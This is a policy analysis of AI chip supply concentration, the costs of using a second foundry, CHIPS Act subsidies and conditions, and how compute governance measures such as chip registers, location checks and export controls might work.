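A second foundry could still help. TrendForce reports that TSMC's 5nm, 4nm and 3nm capacity was fully booked in the second quarter, so dies are in short supply as well. A rival can also supply some of the other parts. Intel has its own packaging technique, and Samsung is the only company that makes all three: leading-edge dies, high-bandwidth memory and advanced packages. If Samsung's yields were good enough, it could relieve all three shortages.

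### Why buyers rarely use two foundries

In 2015, Apple split production of the iPhone 6s's A9 processor between Samsung and TSMC. Some customers complained that phones with the Samsung version ran out of battery sooner, and Apple responded that battery life differed by only 2–3% in normal use. TSMC alone made the next generation of the processor.

A designer can't simply send the same files to two foundries. Each has its own transistors, wiring rules and libraries of standard circuits, so engineers have to lay out much of the chip again, test it again and pay for a second set of masks. Achilles and colleagues quote an estimate of over $500 million for designing a 5nm chip. Adapting a finished design should cost less. If it costs $300 million, the extra cost per wafer depends on how many wafers the buyer orders from the second foundry:

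| Wafers from the second foundry | Redesign cost per wafer | As a share of a $20,000 wafer |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | $30,000 | 150% |
| 50,000 | $6,000 | 30% |
| 200,000 | $1,500 | 7.5% |

Nvidia could afford to design a second version of its best-selling processors, but a start-up could not. Even Nvidia, which brings out new AI processors about once a year, may find it harder to spare the engineers than the money. A second version that arrived a year late would compete with Nvidia's own next product.

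While AI chips are scarce, a foundry's yield matters more than its wafer price. With the defect rates from the earlier example, Nvidia gets enough dies for about 14 processors from a TSMC wafer and about 6 from a weaker foundry's wafer. At $30,000 a processor, the difference is worth about $240,000 in sales, 12 times the price of the wafer. A buyer that has to give up a TSMC wafer to get one from the rival would lose money even if the rival's wafer were free. But if the rival's wafer adds to TSMC's supply, it brings in over $190,000 in sales, provided there is enough packaging and memory.

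The decision therefore depends on whether the buyer would lose supply from TSMC. At least one potential Rapidus customer is already hesitating because it fears this. Regaining that supply could take years, since TSMC says customers now start working with it at least two to three years before they need the chips. Little public evidence shows TSMC punishing customers who leave, and Tesla's plan to use both TSMC and another foundry for AI5 shows that some buyers will take the risk.

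### Policies aimed at buyers

Achilles and colleagues argue that buyers' behaviour could undermine the CHIPS Act. Their main example is a deal, reported in 2023, that gave Apple special prices and TSMC's entire supply of 3nm chips for that year in return for a multi-year commitment. In their view, such deals deprive Apple's competitors of chips and TSMC's competitors of orders. They write that "this consolidation is the result of business practices, not economies of scale", and point to memory chips, where companies also need huge fabs but compete hard.

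They are right that grants don't bring orders, as Intel found in Ohio and Samsung in Texas. But their comparison with memory doesn't show that business practices are to blame. They acknowledge that memory chips from different makers are nearly interchangeable, so buyers can switch without a redesign. The Apple deal is also weaker evidence than it seems. Apple got all of TSMC's 3nm capacity after Intel cancelled its orders, and a large early order gives a foundry the volume it needs to raise its yield. The evidence on learning, and GlobalFoundries' decision to give up 7nm because of the cost, suggest that scale matters a great deal.

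Achilles and colleagues want the Commerce Department to aim for four independent leading-edge foundries and to give more money to TSMC's challengers. Counting Rapidus, four companies outside China are already developing leading-edge processes to offer customers, but that hasn't given most AI chip designers a real choice. To bring in orders, Achilles and colleagues propose a law requiring fabless firms to use at least two foundries. Ideally, they say, the largest fabless firms would also buy 30% of their chips from fabs in the United States.

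The 30% rule would do little for competition, because buyers could meet it with wafers from TSMC's fabs in Arizona. The proposed tax credits for electronics with American-made chips have the same problem.

A rule requiring chip designers to use two foundries does target competition, but it could reduce supply if it came too soon. Suppose every designer had to buy at least a fifth of its advanced chips, by value, from a foundry other than TSMC. Designers could then spend at most four times as much at TSMC as at other foundries. If Samsung were the only alternative and devoted its whole foundry to advanced chips, its current revenue of $3.3 billion a quarter would limit purchases from TSMC to about $13 billion, compared with about $31 billion now. The rule would also let Samsung charge almost any price. Applying it only to chips designed several years from now would give rivals time to build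 capacity. The rule would also have to cover each important product separately, or Nvidia could comply by having another foundry make its networking chips.

A proposal to make foundries serve all customers on roughly equal terms, as railways and telephone companies must, addresses customers' fear of losing their place in the queue. The Commerce Department could have made this a condition of TSMC's grant. The rule would be hard to enforce because TSMC can give many legitimate reasons for serving one customer before another. Banning special terms for large early orders could also make new nodes harder to finance.

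Rewards carry less risk of reducing supply. If adapting an AI processor to a second foundry cost $300 million, the government could pay half the cost for ten processors with $1.5 billion, about 4% of the CHIPS Act's factory fund. A company with a finished second design could more believably threaten to leave TSMC, but it could also take the money and never place an order. The government could avoid that by paying designers a subsidy for each wafer they buy from a foundry with a small share of leading-edge sales. A subsidy of $6,200 a wafer, the cost gap in the earlier example, would cost $620 million a year for 100,000 wafers.

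Large customers can also insist on a second source. In the early 1980s IBM required one for the processor in its personal computer, so Intel licensed the design to AMD, which later became Intel's main competitor. The American military had a similar policy when it was the chip industry's most important customer. Government purchases fell from 47% of semiconductor sales in 1960 to 5% in 1973, according to Achilles and colleagues. Today the customers with the most influence over AI chips are cloud companies such as Microsoft, Amazon and Google. They could demand that Nvidia use two foundries, but so far they also use TSMC to make their own AI processors.

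## What the results mean for the governance of compute

Relying on one foundry is a problem for buyers of AI chips, but it can make rules on AI easier for a government to enforce. Governments can influence who builds powerful AI, and how, through the supply and use of AI chips, an approach called compute governance ("compute" is short for computing power). Subsidies for chip factories affect this approach because they can change how many companies the rules must cover, and in which countries.

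### The case for governing AI through chips

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) gave an early full statement of the argument for governing AI through compute. Developers need large numbers of advanced chips to build the most capable AI systems. Officials can count those chips, whoever holds a chip can keep others from using it, and only a few companies make them. If this is true, a government can see who is able to train a powerful model, steer chips towards some projects, and cut off developers who break the rules. Data and algorithms are much harder to control because anyone with a copy can make another.

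Training a frontier model takes many chips, but the number needed to reach any fixed level of ability falls quickly. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) cites estimates that better algorithms reduce the computing power needed for a given level by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. If a model takes 100,000 chips to train today, an equally capable one would take about 410 chips after five years at the low rate, or about 28 after two years at the high rate. Sastry and colleagues accept that this weakens compute governance, but expect the most capable models to keep needing the most chips as long as larger scale brings better results. A rule for the leading developers can therefore stay effective for longer than a rule meant to prevent anyone from gaining a particular dangerous ability.

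Counting AI chips is easier than finding out what they are used for. Epoch AI, a research group, estimates that five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025. Its *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* puts the share owned by Chinese companies at just over 5%. The data miss some owners and don't show how anyone uses the chips.

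Software can recognise AI training from signs such as power use and network traffic. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) reports 95% accuracy when nobody tries to hide the training. Suppose a cloud company runs 1,000 large jobs, 10 of them undeclared training runs, and the software correctly classifies 95% of the training runs and 95% of the other jobs. It will catch nine or ten of the training runs but also flag about 50 other jobs, so about five in six alarms will be false.

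Restricting access to chips works only as well as the checks on buyers. Huawei got dies from TSMC through intermediaries, although American rules had barred TSMC from supplying Huawei. Chips also stop being the bottleneck once a model has been trained. Barnett notes that a model trained on 10,000 or 100,000 processors can run on a few, and that the files for the best downloadable models, at about a terabyte, fit on an ordinary hard drive.

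The claim that few companies make AI chips has held up best. Sastry and colleagues estimated that TSMC had about 90% of the foundry work for outside customers at 10nm and below in 2020, and Samsung had the rest. The rough calculation from 2026 sales gives TSMC about the same share of the two companies' advanced business. Belfield (2025) argues in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* that chips may be easier to monitor than nuclear material. Each of the dual-use goods that nuclear exporters control has between 6 and 59 manufacturers, while several steps in making AI chips depend on a single company.

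Work since 2025 has been more specific about what engineers can build. Ansari rates 20 ways of monitoring or controlling chips and finds that the ones a treaty would need most are the least developed. For example, a tamper-resistant meter inside each chip would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to come into wide use. If work began now, such meters would not be common until sometime between 2032 and 2034.

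Ansari also warns that the period in which manufacturing is concentrated enough for such measures is ending. The foundry data don't support this so far, since TSMC's market share has grown. Changes in how developers train models seem to be the more pressing threat to these measures. Start-ups have already trained models with up to 10 billion parameters on machines spread across continents, linked by ordinary internet connections. These models are far smaller than the leading ones, but the technique would make large training runs harder to detect.

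### Three ways the chip supply could develop

| | TSMC grows, partly in the United States | A second supplier in an allied country | A separate Chinese supply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foundries a regulator must reach | One | Two | SMIC as well, which only China can regulate |
| Whose law applies | Taiwan's and America's | The ally's too, for example South Korea's or Japan's | China's for chips made there |
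| Supply if Taiwan is cut off | About 9% of TSMC's 5nm family now, perhaps 30% of 2nm and newer later | The same, plus the second supplier's output | China's continues; everyone else's depends on the other two columns |
| Who can withhold chips | TSMC, Taiwan and the United States | The United States, but neither foundry alone | China from its customers; the United States no longer from China |

These outcomes can overlap. SMIC already makes AI chips for Huawei, so the third outcome has partly happened. Its importance depends on how many of these chips SMIC can make.

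A second foundry would not add much to a regulator's work. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) puts the number of AI chip fabs at fewer than 20. TSMC is building 13 plants in Taiwan and plans a dozen in Arizona, including packaging plants, so its own growth will add more sites to inspect than a rival with one or two fabs would. The rival would also buy its lithography machines from ASML and its memory from the same three companies, and would probably make chips for the same designers. A rule for ASML or Nvidia would therefore still cover most of the supply.

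Adding a second government to the AI chip supply chain could affect governance more than adding a second company. The United States can already apply its export rules to chips that foreign companies make with American tools, which is how it stopped TSMC from supplying Huawei. But it has to consider its allies' interests. The American defence bill of December 2026 would tighten controls on chipmaking equipment for China but exempt plants that foreign companies already have there, according to Busan Ilbo's *美 국방수권법안에 반도체 3법… 삼성·SK 기존 중국공장 예외* (2026). The exemption would mainly benefit Samsung and SK hynix. If Samsung also became an important supplier of AI processors, South Korea would have more influence over such rules.

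TSMC's move to Arizona gives American officials less new legal power than it seems to, since their export rules already applied to its fabs in Taiwan. The main gain is that they can inspect the Phoenix site and demand its records without asking Taiwan. In an emergency, they could also order the fab to put American customers first.

In a crisis over Taiwan, a second supplier would help only if it was already making a lot of chips. Suppose the world outside China makes 100 units of leading-edge chips, and TSMC has 30% of its capacity in Arizona. If TSMC makes all 100, then 30 remain when Taiwan is cut off. If a rival outside Taiwan makes 20, then 44 remain (24 from Arizona and 20 from the rival). Buyers who had designed only for TSMC would need a year or more to adapt their processors before they could use the rival's 20 units. The rival would matter more in the longer run, because it could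 keep developing new nodes, which the Arizona fabs could not do by themselves.

A separate Chinese supply would change who comes out ahead in such a crisis. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will produce less than 4% as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2026. If a blockade cut Nvidia's output to 9% of its normal level and left Huawei's unchanged, Huawei would produce up to 44% as much as Nvidia. If Huawei could use only Chinese-made memory, its output would be around 1% of Nvidia's normal level, or around 11% of Nvidia's reduced output. American companies would keep the large stock of chips they already own, so their lead would shrink slowly.

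A second supplier would protect buyers if TSMC refused them, but not if the US government barred them from buying advanced chips. A start-up that TSMC turned away in favour of Nvidia could go to Samsung or Rapidus. Both foundries use American tools, so they would probably have to refuse a start-up that the US government had barred.

Only China's own chip supply would put some buyers beyond American control. Sastry and colleagues warned in 2024 that denying chips to China would encourage it to build a supply chain without American companies. Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* (2025) reports that developers have begun to train some models on Chinese chips, and links this to the export controls. But Epoch AI expects Huawei's chips to stay three to four years behind Nvidia's through 2030. Few buyers outside China would therefore choose them if they could get Nvidia's.

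### Should the supply stay concentrated?

Barnett, who works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, makes the clearest case for concentration. He thinks governments should keep the means to stop the training of dangerous AI systems, since they may one day want to do so. Inspectors can track new chips more easily as they leave a few fabs than after companies have sold them around the world, so he calls the narrow supply chain "a governance asset" and wants export controls on equipment to preserve it. He recommends acting early because nobody can predict when control will be lost.

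Others want more suppliers. Achilles and colleagues object to TSMC's market power, while Cytera is more concerned about resilience and wants the United States to treat democratic allies as assets. He says TSMC's American expansion benefits both sides because the United States gains capacity and Taiwan keeps its central place in chipmaking. But if Taiwan keeps that place, much of the danger from a crisis over the island would remain.

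Supporters of compute governance also worry about concentrated power. Sastry and colleagues warn that governments could use control over chips to suppress dissent, and that companies could try to capture the regulator. They suggest leaving consumer devices and small-scale computing alone and putting legal safeguards on the rest. Ansari expects many states to reject any system that lets one country switch off chips remotely. A country with only one source of chips would struggle to refuse such a system, but would have a strong reason to look for another source.

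Having only one supplier can make rules harder to enforce. If TSMC broke a rule, a regulator could fine it but could not suspend its production without stopping most of the world's supply of AI chips. With a second supplier, suspension would be a more credible threat, at least for chips that both foundries could make.

A foundry that is short of customers has more reason to accept a suspicious one. TSMC's fabs are full, so it loses little by turning away a buyer who won't say where the chips are going. Samsung had an empty fab in Texas in 2025, and Rapidus has no volume orders. A government that subsidizes a rival to TSMC should therefore check carefully who the rival's customers are. But the breach involving Huawei happened at TSMC, so a dominant supplier doesn't always check its customers well either.

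The two sides disagree less about subsidies than they appear to. At a minimum, Barnett wants chipmaking equipment to go only to places likely to comply with a future agreement. Texas, Ohio and Hokkaido would probably qualify, so his argument doesn't rule out subsidising Samsung, Intel or Rapidus there. It is a much stronger argument against policies that speed up China's separate supply. This is a problem for Barnett, because the export controls he favours slow SMIC by denying it machines but also drive customers to it.

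### What governments could ask for in return for subsidies

The main conditions on CHIPS Act awards cover construction, profits and expansion in China, but not where the finished chips go. A foundry could help track them because it knows how many wafers it makes and for whom. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) proposes a global register of production volumes, chip specifications and sales, along with records of who holds each powerful chip after it leaves the factory.

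Such records would have to count working dies, because wafer counts are too imprecise. A fab that makes 20,000 wafers a month, each holding 64 large AI dies, produces 1.28 million dies a month, including defective ones. If the foundry reported a yield of 44.5% when the true yield was 45%, 6,400 working dies a month would be missing from the records. That is enough for 3,200 two-die processors a month, or about 38,000 a year, which is within Barnett's range for training a leading model. Fabs already test every die, so they could number each working die and have the packaging company confirm that it arrived.

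After a chip is sold, a location check could show whether it has left the country that its export licence names. In one version, a trusted server sends the chip a coded question and times the signed reply. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so

greatest possible distance = 200 km × (round-trip time in milliseconds) ÷ 2

A chip that replies to a server within 10 milliseconds is at most 1,000 kilometres away. A smuggler can delay the reply to make the chip seem farther away, but can't make it seem closer. The check is less useful near a border. Beijing is less than 1,000 kilometres from Seoul, so a server in Seoul would need a faster reply to rule out Beijing. *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem* (Dorsey, 2026) reports a demonstration of such checks on Nvidia's H100 processors.

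A foundry can't add location checks alone, because companies such as Nvidia decide what goes into their chips and firmware. Conditions on TSMC's subsidies are therefore better suited to production records and checks on customers, while location checks belong in the rules for designers. If Congress widened the Section 48D credit to cover chip design, as SEMI and ITIF want, it could make location checks a condition of the credit. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) proposes subsidising buyers instead, for example by helping to pay for chips with built-in controls in public health systems.

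| Requirement | Whom it affects | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| No material expansion in China for ten years | Companies that take CHIPS Act awards or the tax credit | In law |
| Checks on who designed and packaged an advanced chip | Foundries, designers and packaging companies | Commerce Department rule issued in January 2025 |
| A way to detect illegal diversion | Makers and exporters of AI chips | Pending in the Chip Security Act |
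| No sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months | Nvidia and other designers | Pending in the AI Overwatch Act |
| Tighter controls on chipmaking equipment | ASML and other equipment makers | Pending in the Match Act |
| A register of all AI chips | Foundries and owners | Proposed by researchers |

The three pending measures are export controls, so they would apply whether or not a company had received a subsidy. Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, signalled his support on 3 December, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). Six days later all three were in the House's final version of the annual defence bill, and Congress was on track to pass them within days, according to The Business Times' *New export controls put on fast track after Jensen Huang hearing* (2026). China objects to them, as Chow reported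 in July in *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* (2026).

Congress has made the Chip Security Act less demanding. The Senate bill of 2025 gave companies 180 days to add location checks, according to PolicyRisk's *Chip Security Act*. The version that a House committee passed in March 2026 gives the Commerce Department a year to require some kind of security mechanism, and location checks are only one option. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, points out that another option is "periodic" inspections, which an owner could prepare for by moving smuggled chips off the site. Random inspections would be harder to evade.

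Supporters and opponents of chip tracking also disagree about its side effects. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Congress' Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities* argues that a location feature would give attackers a new way into systems that use the chips. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund replies that the checks can protect privacy, and would let the United States approve more exports because officials would worry less about smuggling. If so, tracking would help Nvidia's sales as well as enforcement. The security risk depends heavily on the design, since an attacker can do less with a chip that only responds to a timed request than with one that can be switched off remotely.

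Governments have the most bargaining power before they promise a subsidy. Most of the CHIPS Act's factory grants are already under contract, and TSMC could easily do without the rest of its grant. The tax credit is a stronger tool because it is worth several times as much as the grants. Congress would have to write any conditions into the bill that extends the credit. The same terms would then apply to TSMC, Intel and Samsung, which is fairer to rivals than separate deals.

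### When the regulator is also a shareholder

The US government owns about a tenth of Intel and regulates Intel, its competitors and their customers. The Commerce Department, which hands out the CHIPS Act money, also enforces export controls. At $100 a share, the government's 433 million shares would be worth about $43 billion. If a penalty or a refused export licence cut the share price by 10%, the government would lose $4.3 billion on paper, more than four times what it would collect from a $1 billion fine.

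The bigger worry is how the government might treat Intel's rivals. Officials could give Nvidia an export licence more readily if it placed orders with Intel, or inspect Samsung's Texas fab more strictly than Intel's. Companies could act on this possibility even if officials never did these things openly. Other countries would then have good reason to see American chip rules as commercial policy.

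Owning shares could in theory help a government influence a chipmaker. The Intel stake gives little such influence, because it comes without a board seat or special access to information. Officials would learn more from production records and inspections, which they could require without owning shares.

Other governments have the same conflict of interest. Taiwan's government owns about 6% of TSMC and decides which of the company's processes can go abroad. Japan's government has provided more than half of Rapidus's share capital, and China's state funds have invested in SMIC. So under all three outcomes, buyers would still depend on suppliers partly owned by governments that also make the rules.

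One remedy is to give officials less discretion. A ban that Congress writes into law, like the one in the AI Overwatch Act, leaves less room to favour Intel than licences that Commerce grants case by case. The Chip Security Act leaves officials more discretion because it lets Commerce choose the security mechanism. Moving the shares to an independent trustee would also help, although the president would still have authority over both the licences and most of the people who might advise the trustee. Cytera welcomes the July 2026 awards to smaller companies partly because they avoid permanent state ownership.

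### Would cheaper chips speed up AI?

Some people who worry about powerful AI object to the subsidies because more and cheaper chips could bring dangerous systems sooner. Michel opposes the tax credit because it uses public money for the AI buildout.

Subsidies probably lower AI chip prices very little. In the earlier example of a full $20 billion fab, a 35% credit saves about $3,650 of the $10,400 that the building and machines add to the cost of each wafer. A wafer yields enough dies for about 14 Blackwell processors, so the saving is about $250 per processor, less than 1% of a $30,000 price. Buyers would get all of that only if TSMC and Nvidia passed on the whole saving, which they have little reason to do during a shortage.

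Subsidies could matter more by increasing the number of chips, provided that they add fabs instead of moving them and that packaging and memory keep up. Suppose a leading developer then gets 10% more chips than it otherwise would. The time it gains is

time gained = doubling time × log₂(1.1)

Ansari reports that the computing power used to train leading models has doubled about every six months. At that pace, 10% more chips would let developers reach each size of training run about 25 days earlier.

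The gain would be larger if growth slowed. Epoch AI points out that the top developers don't use most of the world's AI computing power today, so they can grow by taking a larger share of it. Within a few years, their share may be so large that they can grow only as fast as chip production. If production then doubled every two years, 10% more chips would equal more than three months of growth.

Withholding subsidies is a weak way to slow AI development. TSMC would probably build much of the same capacity in Taiwan without American money. Denying subsidies to TSMC's rivals would do more to preserve its market power than to limit the number of chips. A limit on large training runs would address the danger directly and would apply to chips from every foundry the government could reach.
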